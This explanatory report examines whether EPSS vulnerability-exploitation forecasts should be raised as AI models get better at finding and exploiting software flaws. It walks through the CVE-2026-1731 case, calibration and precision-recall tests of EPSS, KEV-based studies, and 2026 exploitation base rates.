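# Updating vulnerability exploitation forecasts when AI models become better at hacking

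## What an exploitation forecast is, and the case for raising it

An exploitation forecast is an estimate of the chance that attackers will use a particular software flaw within a stated period. Organisations rely on such forecasts because they cannot fix every flaw at once. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites data from hundreds of companies, which fixed only 15.5% of the open flaws on their systems in a median month. The list of known flaws also keeps growing. MITRE, the non-profit that keeps the public register, published 25,068 new flaws in 2022, and Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports more than 67,000 for 2026 by late September.

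The best-known public forecast comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model fitted to records of past attacks. AI models can now find flaws and write working attacks on them, so forecasts based on past attacks may be too low. Someone then has to decide whether to raise them, by how much, and for which flaws.

### One vulnerability, from report to attack

Attackers used CVE-2026-1731 in ransomware campaigns two weeks after it was published. Its name comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public register of software flaws, and people in the field call any vulnerability on the list "a CVE". This one was in two BeyondTrust products that administrators use to control computers remotely. It let anyone who could reach the server over a network run commands on it without logging in. An autonomous AI research agent from the firm Hacktron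 AI found the flaw.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-1731* (2026), the official record, shows that BeyondTrust reserved the identifier on 31 January and that it was published on 6 February. Jaiswal, Hacktron's chief research officer, says BeyondTrust patched its cloud customers' systems between those dates, within two days of the report. Customers who ran the software on their own machines got the patch with the public announcement and had to install it themselves. Help Net Security's *BeyondTrust fixes easy-to-exploit pre-auth RCE vulnerability in remote access tools (CVE-2026-1731)* (2026) reports Hacktron's estimate that about 8,500 such installations faced the internet. Attackers can also study a patch, comparing the old code with the new to find the flaw.

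The flaw also received a severity rating of 9.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), according to Cal-CSIC's *BeyondTrust OS Command Injection Vulnerability*, an advisory from California's cybersecurity centre. A CVSS rating describes how easily an attack could work and how much damage it could do. It is not a probability, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that the part most users receive does not change when new information comes in after disclosure.

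On 10 February the security firm Rapid7 published a full technical analysis based on the patch, along with exploit code, a program that uses the flaw. Security researchers call this kind of published demonstration a proof of concept. Greig reports that Google's analysts saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. The fourth day was also 10 February, so it is unclear whether the first attackers needed the public code.

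On 13 February the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists flaws with evidence of exploitation in the wild, meaning real attacks on systems without their owners' consent. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-1731* lists a repair deadline only three days later. The firm VulnCheck keeps its own KEV catalog.

Exploitation is zero-day if attackers first use a flaw on or before the day it is disclosed, which in this case was 6 February, and n-day if they first use it later. Some writers reserve "zero-day" for flaws that attackers use before the vendor knows of them. Intel 471, a threat intelligence firm, classifies the exploitation of CVE-2026-1731 as n-day. AI had a part in discovering the flaw, but none of these accounts traces the attacks to AI.

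### What a score of 0.05 claims

EPSS gives every published CVE a new score each day. A score of 0.05 means a 5% probability that sensors somewhere on the internet will record exploitation activity against that CVE in the next 30 days.

Jacobs and colleagues count any recorded attempt as exploitation, whether or not it succeeds and whether or not the targeted machine has the flaw. EPSS forecasts 30 days ahead because users found the first version's one-year forecasts of little help in planning the next round of patching.

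Readers most often miss that EPSS forecasts exploitation somewhere on the internet. Michael Roytman, one of the original EPSS authors, compares the system to a weather forecast in CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026), but it forecasts rain anywhere, and a given organisation may stay dry. Tenable cites a 2024 study by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST, the association of incident response teams that hosts EPSS, which found that fewer than 5% of exploited vulnerabilities saw attempts against more than one in ten organisations. An essay that O'Reilly published contrasts two firms with the same CVE, and therefore the same EPSS score: one exposes the vulnerable code to the internet, while the other has it on an internal system that accepts input from a single service account.

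A score of 0.05 is probably about twice the average. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the announcement of the version released on 15 June 2026, puts the result of random guessing at about 0.025 on its measure of ranking quality. If that measure is the one the team used for version 3, this result equals the share of CVEs that attackers use in the test window, which would be about one in 40, or some 8,000 of the 318,000 CVEs that the model covers. A team with twenty CVEs that each score 0.05 can expect attackers somewhere to try about one of them within the month. If the twenty are independent, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

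The model learns these probabilities from past attacks. For version 3, four data partners with sensors around the world reported which CVEs they saw under attack on which days. Each CVE gets a 1 for every day it was seen under attack and a 0 for every other day. The model also takes in 1,477 input variables, including whether exploit code is on GitHub or in the attack toolkit Metasploit, whether CISA lists the flaw, who made the software, the type of weakness, the elements of its CVSS rating, and the number of days since publication. An algorithm called gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each trained to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. The team trained the final model on twelve months of data ending in October 2022 and tested it on the attacks of that December.

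EPSS scores can change in two ways. The inputs change daily, so a CVE's score can jump when someone posts exploit code. The learned relation between inputs and attacks changes only when the makers train a new version. In mid-April 2026 OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-1731* (2026) listed the BeyondTrust flaw at 80%, but the attacks had begun two months earlier. The score on 6 February, when neither exploit code nor attacks had appeared, is a harder test of the forecast. The flaw had no score before that date because EPSS covers only published CVEs, which excludes zero-day attacks on undisclosed flaws.

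### Checking a forecast on 100 vulnerabilities

In this example, each of 100 vulnerabilities has one of three scores, and attackers use six of the vulnerabilities in the next 30 days. The table, whose figures are all invented, shows two ways those six could be spread across the scores.

| Score | Vulnerabilities | Expected exploited | Exploited, case A | Exploited, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5 | 2.0 | 3 | 2 |
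| 0.08 | 15 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 100 | 4.0 | 6 | 6 |

The base rate is the share of a defined set of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit within a defined time, here 6%. It depends heavily on both the set and the time. Jacobs and colleagues found that attackers exploited 6.4% of all published CVEs over six and a half years, but only about 4% in December 2022 alone. CISA's catalog at the time listed about 0.5% of published CVEs.

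The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of vulnerabilities exploited divided by the number the scores predicted. In both cases, six were exploited and the scores add up to 4.0, so the ratio is 1.5. With a sample this small, that is only weak evidence that the scores are too low. If the scores were correct and the events independent, six or more vulnerabilities would still be exploited about one time in five.

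Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies at each score. In case A, attackers exploited somewhat more vulnerabilities in every group than forecast. In case B, the forecasts for the upper two groups are about right, and nearly all of the excess comes from the 80 vulnerabilities with the lowest forecasts, of which attackers exploited three instead of the expected 0.8.

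Discrimination is how well the scores rank exploited vulnerabilities above unexploited ones. One measure of it is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited vulnerability has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, counting ties as half. This probability is 87% in case A and 68% in case B.

A uniform uplift multiplies every score by the same factor, here 1.5. The expected total becomes six and the overall ratio becomes 1.0 in both cases. This is a reasonable correction in case A. In case B, it raises the top group from a correct 0.40 to 0.60 and leaves the bottom group at 0.015, although nearly 4% of that group was attacked. A uniform uplift also never changes the ranking. A team that multiplies the scores by 1.5 and patches everything above 0.10 patches the same CVEs it would have patched with the old scores and a threshold of 0.067.

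### What AI models can now do, and what people conclude from it

Frontier models can do most of the technical work of finding a flaw and turning it into an attack. They find bugs in source code that human reviewers missed for years, and they turn patches into exploits. The better ones also combine several minor flaws into one working attack. Cloudflare tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on more than 50 of its own code repositories. The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains* reports that the model wrote, compiled and ran its own proof-of-concept programs, whereas earlier models had left such exploit chains unfinished. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that Google stopped a mass attack planned by criminals, who it believes used AI to develop the exploit.

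Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), published on 10 April in the same week as Mythos Preview, advises defenders to patch everything in CISA's KEV catalog immediately, then everything above an EPSS threshold they choose. It recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Its reasoning is that models excel at the mechanical work of turning a patch into an exploit, so the time between the two is shrinking. It also advises teams to plan for ten times as many findings. It recommends a faster response to existing EPSS scores, but does not say the scores are too low or offer a factor by which to raise them.

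In *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*, Empirical Security, which makes EPSS, welcomes the advice but stresses that a global model lacks local context, such as which systems an organisation runs and which of them an attacker can reach. Empirical Security sells models that supply this context, so it has an interest in the point, but the point is sound.

*The "AI Vulnerability Storm"*, a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, dated 1 May 2026, goes further on the risk itself. It holds that AI has significantly increased the likelihood that attackers will discover new vulnerabilities, create exploits and use them at scale. It tells security leaders to "adjust risk calculations" but, again, doesn't say by how much. It classes an outdated risk model as a critical risk, allows 45 days for the revision, and asks leaders to re-examine their assumptions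 about patch windows, the scarcity of exploits and the frequency of incidents. An appendix adds a caveat relevant to the size of any adjustment: the time from disclosure to exploit has collapsed over the years without a proportional rise in the impact of exploitation, and many of the most consequential recent incidents began with stolen credentials, social engineering or compromised suppliers.

Some would drop the scores altogether. Ramy Houssaini of Cloudflare told CSO Online that both CVSS and EPSS are "fundamentally outdated", because EPSS relies on 30 days of lagging data while exploits now take minutes. He misreads the 30 days, which are the period EPSS forecasts; version 3 was trained on a full year of data. His point about speed is stronger, because a score that changes once a day is too slow for attacks that arrive within hours of disclosure.

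Others expect the effect to be uneven. Intel 471 foresees less time to patch and broader automation of n-day attacks "rather than instant, autonomous zero-day discovery". Google's analysts counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, Greig reports. They attribute the rise to quick, targeted use of high-risk flaws, not to a surge in zero-days. If they are right, the odds of exploitation have risen most for serious flaws that have a public patch and affect internet-facing products, and perhaps hardly at all for the rest.

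There is also a case for leaving the forecasts alone for now. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, VulnCheck found that flaws discovered with AI were no more or less likely to be attacked in the first half of 2026 than other flaws. A VulnCheck researcher told Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, that AI has so far helped more with finding vulnerabilities than with exploiting them. However, VulnCheck's comparison is based on how flaws were discovered, and attackers can use a model to work out an exploit from a patch regardless of who found the flaw. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, grants that Mythos is very good but complains that the industry has forgotten how organisations actually get compromised.

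Much of this disagreement is about different quantities. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published CVEs rose 105% in a year while additions to CISA's catalog rose 37%. Defenders face more exploited flaws, but on those figures the ratio of exploited to published flaws has fallen by about a third. The ratio is rough because the catalog also takes in older CVEs. A rise in the count doesn't prove that any single score is too low, since there may just be more vulnerabilities with the same chance of being exploited. Attacks that were coming anyway may also come sooner, which matters greatly to a team that patches monthly. A CVE's EPSS score needs raising only if the chance of attack has gone up for CVEs with its characteristics by more than the daily inputs already capture. Raising all scores uniformly also requires that the chance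 has gone up by about the same factor for every CVE. Nobody quoted here has proposed such a factor.

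## Checking how well existing scores forecast exploitation

Before raising a forecast, a team needs to know how far off it already was. Suppose attackers used 1.3 times as many vulnerabilities as EPSS predicted before AI models could write exploits, and 1.5 times as many today. Exploitation is now 50% above the forecast, but the ratio of actual to predicted exploitation has grown by only about 15%. Researchers have tested EPSS since 2019, but most tests measure how well it ranks vulnerabilities, and far fewer check whether about 5% of the vulnerabilities scored 0.05 are exploited.

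### Coverage, efficiency and rare events

Coverage and efficiency measure how well a patching rule such as "fix everything that scores 0.08 or more" performs. Coverage (recall, in statistics) is the share of all exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects. Efficiency (precision) is the share of the selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. The EPSS team also reports effort, the share of all vulnerabilities that the rule selects.

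Under this rule, a team in the previous section's invented example patches 20 of its 100 vulnerabilities. In case A, five of the six exploited vulnerabilities are among those 20, so coverage is 83% and efficiency is 25%. In case B, only three are, so coverage drops to 50% and efficiency to 15%.

Lowering the threshold usually raises coverage and lowers efficiency. Plotting efficiency against coverage at every threshold gives a precision-recall curve, and the area under it summarizes the quality of the ranking in one number. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the base rate for a random one, because a random ranking's efficiency is close to the base rate at every threshold.

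The previous section's simpler measure of discrimination, the chance that an exploited vulnerability outranks an unexploited one, makes forecasts of rare events look better than they are. If attackers exploit 250 of 10,000 vulnerabilities, and a threshold selects 90% of the exploited ones and only 10% of the rest, a team that patches everything selected will fix 225 exploited vulnerabilities and 975 that nobody attacks, an efficiency of 19%. Jacobs and colleagues chose the precision-recall area because of this imbalance between exploited and unexploited vulnerabilities. But that area changes with the base rate, so two areas are comparable only if they come from the same vulnerabilities over the same period.

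### The makers' own tests

In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) fitted the first EPSS model to 25,159 CVEs published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers exploited 921 of them (3.7%) within a year of publication. The model was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It added up points for 16 characteristics, such as the vendor and whether exploit code was public, and converted the total into a probability of exploitation within that first year.

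The team then drew a calibration plot, grouping vulnerabilities by forecast and comparing each group's forecast with the share that attackers actually exploited. The line ran close to the diagonal that marks perfect agreement, mostly within the 95% confidence band. The averages agreed slightly less well. The mean forecast was 3.0%, and if it covers the same vulnerabilities as the observed 3.7%, the observed-to-expected ratio was about 1.2. Any such gap appeared years before AI could have contributed to it.

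Version 3 of EPSS came out in March 2023. Jacobs and colleagues tested it on the attacks of December 2022 and measured an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.7795, against 0.4288 for version 2 and 0.051 for CVSS base scores. A threshold of 0.36 gave the best balance of coverage and efficiency. Patching every CVE that scored at least 0.36 would have meant patching 3.5% of all published CVEs. This would have covered 67.8% of the CVEs that attackers used that month, and 78.5% of the patched CVEs would have been ones that attackers used.

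Version 4 followed in March 2025. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 slowly lost a little accuracy over its two years in use, so some decay is normal for a model of this kind. It also compares version 4 with the common rule of patching everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more. That rule required 50.7% effort to reach 74.6% coverage, with 6% efficiency. Version 4 reached about the same coverage with 6% effort and 47% efficiency.

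Version 5 has supplied the public scores since 15 June 2026. Empirical Security reports that it scored 0.633 on its makers' measure, a solid gain in ranking over version 4, which scored 0.514 on the same data in early May. Version 4's 0.514 isn't comparable with version 3's 0.7795, so the drop doesn't show that exploitation has become much harder to forecast. The outcome data have since grown to include malware activity and detections on individual machines, the number of CVEs has risen by two-thirds, and the base rate seems to have fallen from about 4% to 2.5%. The independent studies described below all tested earlier versions.

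### Two meanings of "exploited"

In the makers' tests of EPSS, any attempt that a sensor records counts as exploitation. In *Probably Don't Rely on EPSS Yet* (2022), Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, called the phrase "exploited in the wild" misleading for version 2. As far as Spring could tell, the model forecast only whether an intrusion detection system would match an attempt to one of its signatures, and only on the networks of AlienVault or Fortinet customers who shared data. Signatures existed for about 10% of CVEs, so attacks on the rest could not count.

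Signature writers also set their priorities according to the networks they protect. Spring guessed that most of these networks belonged to midsize, English-speaking office businesses in North America, and advised organisations to check whether their own networks were similar before relying on the scores.

Some of this is out of date, since version 3 had four data partners and version 4 added further kinds of detection. But the main objection still holds. A forecast can be perfectly calibrated for the attacks that sensors record and still be too low once undetected attacks are counted. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors are best at detecting network attacks on internet-facing systems and worse with industrial, medical and other connected devices. The sensors can also lead to an error in the opposite direction because they cannot distinguish a criminal's attempt from a researcher's,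 though the team believes researchers account for little of the activity.

Outsiders generally cannot get the sensor data, so most test EPSS against CISA's KEV catalog, which is a much narrower measure of exploitation. According to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), CISA lists a CVE only if a fix or workaround exists and the product matters to the US government or critical infrastructure. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) counted 1,513 CVEs in CISA's catalog and 4,599 in VulnCheck's in February 2026. It also found 14 exploited CVEs that were missing from both in August 2025. The date CISA lists a CVE is a poor guide to when attacks began, because staff add entries by hand, usually on working days. An attack that comes to light on a Saturday can take two or three days to appear.

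The sensors behind EPSS version 4 recorded exploitation attempts against about 12,000 CVEs a month, while CISA added 245 to its catalog in all of 2025, according to *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025), a SCADA StrangeLove blog post by the researcher Gordeychik. In December 2022, only 5.9% of the CVEs with attempts recorded by the sensors were in CISA's catalog, and nearly half of the catalog had no recorded attempts that month.

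The two outcomes also measure different events. Sensor data show everything attackers are using in a given month, including flaws they have used for years, while a KEV listing marks a CVE's first appearance in the catalog. Over six and a half years, the sensors behind version 3 recorded attacks on 12,243 CVEs, and nearly 8,000 CVEs were under attack in December 2022 alone. So roughly two-thirds of the flaws attacked in that period were still being attacked in its last month. A model can achieve a large precision-recall area by learning which old flaws attackers keep using, even if it is not very good at predicting which flaw they will start using next. A faster route from patch to exploit would make the most difference for new flaws.

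### Using the scores a team could have seen

A fair test uses only scores from before the outcome. Once an attack becomes known, researchers publish exploit code, CISA may list the CVE, and more references to it appear, which can all raise its score. Today's scores for last year's exploited flaws therefore make EPSS appear to have predicted many of them. Scores can also change quickly. For example, CVE-2025-68613 scored 0.035 seven days after publication and 0.638 after thirty, and CISA listed it about seven weeks later.

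Splitting the data at random can also leak information, because the model trains on some vulnerabilities that are newer than those in the test. Jacobs and colleagues warned about this in the 2019 paper. Their main test used only vulnerabilities published after the training period, and they ran a random split just for comparison.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, designed their comparison of EPSS and CVSS around this problem. They separately analysed CVEs published from 17 March to 31 December 2025 and those from the first three months of 2026. They used archives to rebuild both scores for every CVE as they stood 30 days after publication, with all EPSS scores coming from version 4. After removing withdrawn CVEs and those that CISA had already listed, they selected the top 5% by each score, which was 1,919 of 38,368 CVEs for 2025 and 758 of 15,141 for early 2026. They counted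 a selected CVE as a hit if CISA listed it within the next 180 days.

The table gives the main results along with the variants the researchers ran on day 7 and with other budgets.

| Cohort | Day of scoring | Budget | Later listed by CISA | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | 5% | 40 | 16 | 5 (3 to 9) |
| 2025 | 30 | 1% | 40 | 8 | 5 (3 to 9) |
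| 2025 | 30 | 10% | 40 | 20 | 9 (3 to 9) |
| 2025 | 7 | 5% | 60 | 23 | 14 (8 to 21) |
| Early 2026 | 30 | 5% | 11 | 3 | 4 (1 to 5) |
| Early 2026 | 30 | 1% | 11 | 2 | 1 (1 to 1) |
| Early 2026 | 30 | 10% | 11 | 3 | 5 (1 to 5) |
| Early 2026 | 7 | 5% | 16 | 6 | 5 (1 to 6) |

The ranges in the last column come from ties. CVSS has only 101 possible values, and in the 2025 cohort the 5% budget ran out among the 3,743 CVEs that scored 9.8. Another 241 CVEs scored higher, which left 1,678 places for the 3,743. The researchers filled those places in order of publication and caught two of the six tied CVEs that CISA later listed. Other ways of breaking the tie could have caught anywhere from none to all six, giving CVSS a total between three and nine, compared with 16 for EPSS.

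In early 2026, CVSS could have caught anywhere from one to five CVEs, depending on how tied CVEs were ordered. EPSS caught three, so the apparent win for CVSS depends on that order. EPSS scores have many more distinct values, and ties made no difference to its result in either main comparison. The CVSS result also depends heavily on who supplied the rating. When the researchers used only ratings from the US National Vulnerability Database, CVSS caught one CVE in 2025 and none in early 2026.

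A random 5% of the list would on average contain two of the 40 later-listed CVEs, so EPSS did eight times better than chance in 2025. In early 2026 it did about five times better. The counts are far too small to attribute the fall in coverage from 40% to 27% to AI, even though the follow-up for the second cohort ran until late October 2026. If the cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is roughly 26% to 55% for 2025 and 10% to 57% for early 2026.

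The researchers had to leave out CVEs that CISA had already listed by day 30. There were 92 of these from the 2025 cohort and 33 from early 2026, in each case at least twice as many as CISA added from the same cohort over the following 180 days. Most of the omitted CVEs were listed by day 7. The main test therefore excludes the fast attacks that worry people most about AI, and a team that waits a month for the scores to stabilize will act after most of the listings have been made.

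### Low scores before a KEV listing

Several researchers have checked what scores EPSS gave CVEs before CISA added them to the KEV catalog. Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, studied version 3 scores for CVEs listed between mid-March 2023 and July 2024. Among the 90 with a CVSS score of 9 or more, all but two of those from 2022 or earlier had high EPSS scores before listing. But of the 57 newer ones, 42 had consistently low scores, mostly in single-digit percentages, and another six stood at around 36% and jumped the day after listing. Of the 250 CVEs of all severities listed in the period, more than two-thirds scored below 36% just before listing.

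Gordeychik's figures for the 245 listings of 2025 are similar. About 83% had an EPSS score when a team would have had to decide. Patching everything that scored 1% or more would have caught about a third of the listed CVEs, and a 10% threshold would have caught about a fifth. *FORGE* (2026) cites both researchers for this pattern and adds that EPSS counts exploit code as a signal without checking that the code works.

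*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) examined all 1,226 CVEs then in the catalog, using EPSS scores from the first of each month and excluding any from after a CVE was listed. Only 19.9% of the CVEs had reached a score of 0.5 before being listed, and 22.4% had no score before then. The paper also compared four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2024, of which CISA listed 13. EPSS scored nine of those 13 below 0.1 and had no score for three. CVSS rated 12 of them 7 or higher, but it also put more than half of the 600 in its top three bands, so following it would have meant patching most of the list.

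The team concludes that EPSS underperforms as a predictive tool. That is a fair warning for an organization that patches only above a high threshold, because most of the new flaws CISA lists will score below it. But the finding is about coverage and doesn't show whether the low scores were wrong. Suppose 30,000 CVEs each have a correct score of 0.01. We would then expect attackers to exploit about 300 of them every month, all with low scores. Mell and Spring likewise note that attackers will exploit many low-probability vulnerabilities when there are this many of them. Testing whether 0.01 was too low also requires counting the CVEs with that score that nobody attacked.

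The KEV catalog can't be used to check the calibration of EPSS, because it can make the scores look much too low or much too high, depending on whether one starts from the listed CVEs or from all CVEs. If version 5 is calibrated to its sensors, its scores across all CVEs should add up to something like 8,000 exploited CVEs a month. CISA lists about 20, so EPSS would look too high by a factor of several hundred.

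The studies show that raising every score by the same modest factor would change little. Multiplying a score of 0.05 by 1.5 gives 0.075, still far below 0.36. Multiplication also can't help with CVEs that have no score when CISA lists them.

Disagreement between scoring systems is even weaker evidence. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) applied four systems, including CVSS and EPSS, to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network that attackers hit in 2015. The systems produced very different priorities for what to fix first. This is roughly what one would expect, since CVSS measures severity and EPSS measures the chance of attack, and it doesn't show which system was right. EPSS scores for power substation equipment were so low that the researchers extended the forecast from 30 days to a year, assuming that each score stayed constant,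 which turns a score of 0.01 into about 0.12. This makes the numbers easier to compare but adds no information about whether the original 0.01 was correct.

### Are the probabilities right?

Nearly all the evidence on calibration comes from the scores' developers. For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues published a plot in which forecasts closely matched observed frequencies, and reported a Brier score of 0.0162. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an exploited CVE, 0 for any other), so lower is better. The team presents it as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on discrimination and on how rare exploitation is. Forecasting the December 2022 base rate of 4% for every CVE would have scored about 0.038. Version 3 did much better, but we can't tell from the Brier score whether its errors were concentrated at certain forecast levels.

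The plot can similarly hide large relative errors at low scores, and most CVEs have scores close to zero. If the model predicts that attackers will exploit 0.5% of a group and they exploit 1%, the point sits half a percentage point off the diagonal, which is too little to notice. But the observed-to-expected ratio for that group is 2, and the group may contain most of the CVE list. This is case B from the previous section, and it matters if AI makes attackers interested in flaws they used to ignore.

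Empirical Security reports that it refined the calibration of version 5 so that scores more closely match observed exploitation. That may well be true, but the announcement includes no plot, Brier score or ratio of observed to expected exploitation.

NIST, the US standards agency, published a proposal in 2025 that relies heavily on calibration. Mell and Spring wanted to estimate the probability that attackers had already exploited a CVE at some point in the past, which they call its LEV, for "likely exploited vulnerabilities". Their method divides the time since the CVE's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and takes the score on the first day of each:

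LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the EPSS scores, with the last one scaled down if its window is incomplete. Each bracket is the chance of no attack in one window, and the product of the brackets is the chance of no attack in any window. For CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin, the score never exceeded 0.16 in twenty windows, but together the scores give a LEV of 0.70.

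Someone who maintains a KEV list can look for CVEs that have a high LEV but are not on the list, or add up the LEV values to estimate how many entries the list should have. A patching team can replace each EPSS score with the highest of three numbers: the score itself, the LEV, and 1 if the CVE is on a KEV list. The result mixes past and future exploitation, so it is no longer a forecast for the next 30 days, and the proposal acknowledges this change of goal.

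The formula gives a lower bound only if EPSS scores are never too high for a CVE without earlier attacks. Mell and Spring argue for this from the design of EPSS, which does not use past sensor detections as an input. The EPSS team tried adding them and found that the model then gave low scores to every CVE without a recorded attack. Mell and Spring infer that scores for previously exploited CVEs are too low, because an attacker with a working exploit tends to keep using it. This is plausible, although version 3 did use a CISA listing as an input and so had some information about past exploitation.

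One weakness in this argument is that multiplying the windows together requires the chance of attack in each window for a CVE that nobody has attacked so far. EPSS was trained on all CVEs, including thousands under constant attack. If it cannot fully separate CVEs that have been attacked from those that haven't, its scores will be too low for the first group and too high for the second, and LEV will overstate the chance of past exploitation.

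The results give some reason to suspect this. Applied to all 273,979 CVEs in January 2025, the formula predicts that attackers had exploited 39,925 of them, or 14.6%. The sensors behind version 3 had recorded 12,243 exploited CVEs in the six and a half years to the end of 2022. The two figures cover different periods, and the sensors surely missed some attacks. Part of the excess also comes from version 1, whose scores were forecasts for a whole year, while the formula treats them as 30-day forecasts. When applied only to the 66,125 CVEs that version 3 had scored from the start, the formula predicts that attackers had exploited 1,006, or 1.5%.

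Mell and Spring describe LEV's margin of error as unknown. They say the possible sources of error include dependence between windows and "calibration error", meaning that EPSS ranks vulnerabilities correctly but sets all the probabilities too high. They could not check for either because no public dataset records when attackers first used each CVE. NIST asked companies with such data to help test LEV.

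Anyone with access to the sensor data could easily run the missing calibration test. The daily EPSS scores are public, and five complete 30-day windows have passed since version 5 came out in June 2026. For each window, they would add up the scores, count the CVEs with exploitation attempts, and compare the two totals separately for low and high scores and for new and old CVEs. A single ratio for all CVEs would mostly reflect long-known flaws under constant attack, not new ones.

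## Measuring the share of vulnerabilities exploited since AI discovery surged

Without the EPSS sensor data, outsiders have to estimate the share by dividing the number of exploited vulnerabilities by the number of published CVEs. Depending on the source, the number of exploited vulnerabilities has risen by 3% to 67% in 2026, while the share of CVEs that attackers exploit has fallen by 8% to 38%. Much of the variation comes from differences in what the sources count.

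### Four choices behind a base rate

A base rate depends on the choice of numerator (which exploited vulnerabilities to count), denominator (which vulnerabilities to compare them with), follow-up time (how long attackers had to act) and source of evidence (whose reports of attacks to accept). Each choice can easily halve or double the rate.

The choice of numerator alone can roughly halve the share for 2025. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 vulnerabilities to its known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog that year, and the monthly totals in SOCRadar's *CVE trends September 2026* (2026) add up to about 48,200 published CVEs, which gives a share of 1.8%. But only 47.7% of the 884 had 2025 identifiers. The rest were older vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation had only just appeared. Counting only those with 2025 identifiers gives 0.9%. Only this lower figure approximates the probability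 that a vulnerability published in 2025 was known to be exploited that year, because the higher one includes the older vulnerabilities.

The denominator, the number of published CVEs, grows when people find more flaws, but also when more organizations register flaws they already know about. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the growth to CVE-issuing bodies clearing backlogs, more security advisories on GitHub, and the amount of new software. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploitation, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, on the grounds that letting more organizations issue CVEs inflated the published total but not the number of exploited flaws. Wider issuance probably raised the exploited count too, since a flaw without a CVE number enters neither count. VulnCheck's half-year report, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), links much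 of the rise in exploited CVEs since 2024 to WordPress plugins, after three WordPress security companies began assigning many more identifiers.

Follow-up time matters most for very new flaws. Hinton reports that Microsoft's October 2026 release contained 1,415 vulnerability advisories and that attackers had already exploited one of the flaws. This gives a rate of 0.07%, but with zero days of follow-up, so it excludes attackers who wait for the patch and reverse-engineer it.

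The number of exploited vulnerabilities depends on the source of evidence. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. For the same months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) has 239, and the monthly totals in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* add up to 146. CISA was the first to report exploitation for 19 of VulnCheck's 495. VulnCheck also runs real vulnerable machines as bait, which it calls canaries. They recorded attacks on 61 of the 495, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

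The number of exploited vulnerabilities that researchers detect depends heavily on which software they use as bait, as a recent case shows. More than 100 CVEs in OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system, came out in November 2026. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck put vulnerable copies, or canaries, online in seven countries. Attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours of their CVE assignment, and over 23 days the canaries recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight OpenEMR flaws. None of the eight is in CISA's catalog. Without the canaries, the public count of exploited OpenEMR flaws might well have stayed at zero. Conventional honeypots also miss many exploited flaws. According to Zero Day Clock, the honeypots it uses have recorded attacks on 45% of the exploited flaws in network devices but only 2% of those in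 operating systems.

### The counts for 2026

The number of disclosed vulnerabilities, which is the denominator of this share, has grown faster than forecast. Google's threat intelligence group counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig, who also reported a forecast of 96,000 CVEs for the whole year. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025, and that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. The pace is still increasing. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 CVEs by the end of August, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 93,450 by 9 November, or roughly 15,000 a month between those dates.

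VulnCheck's 495 exploited vulnerabilities include CVEs of any age, as long as the first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June 2026. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, but the number of CVEs grew by 45%. The ratio of exploited vulnerabilities to CVEs was 1.4%, down from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 (VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026).

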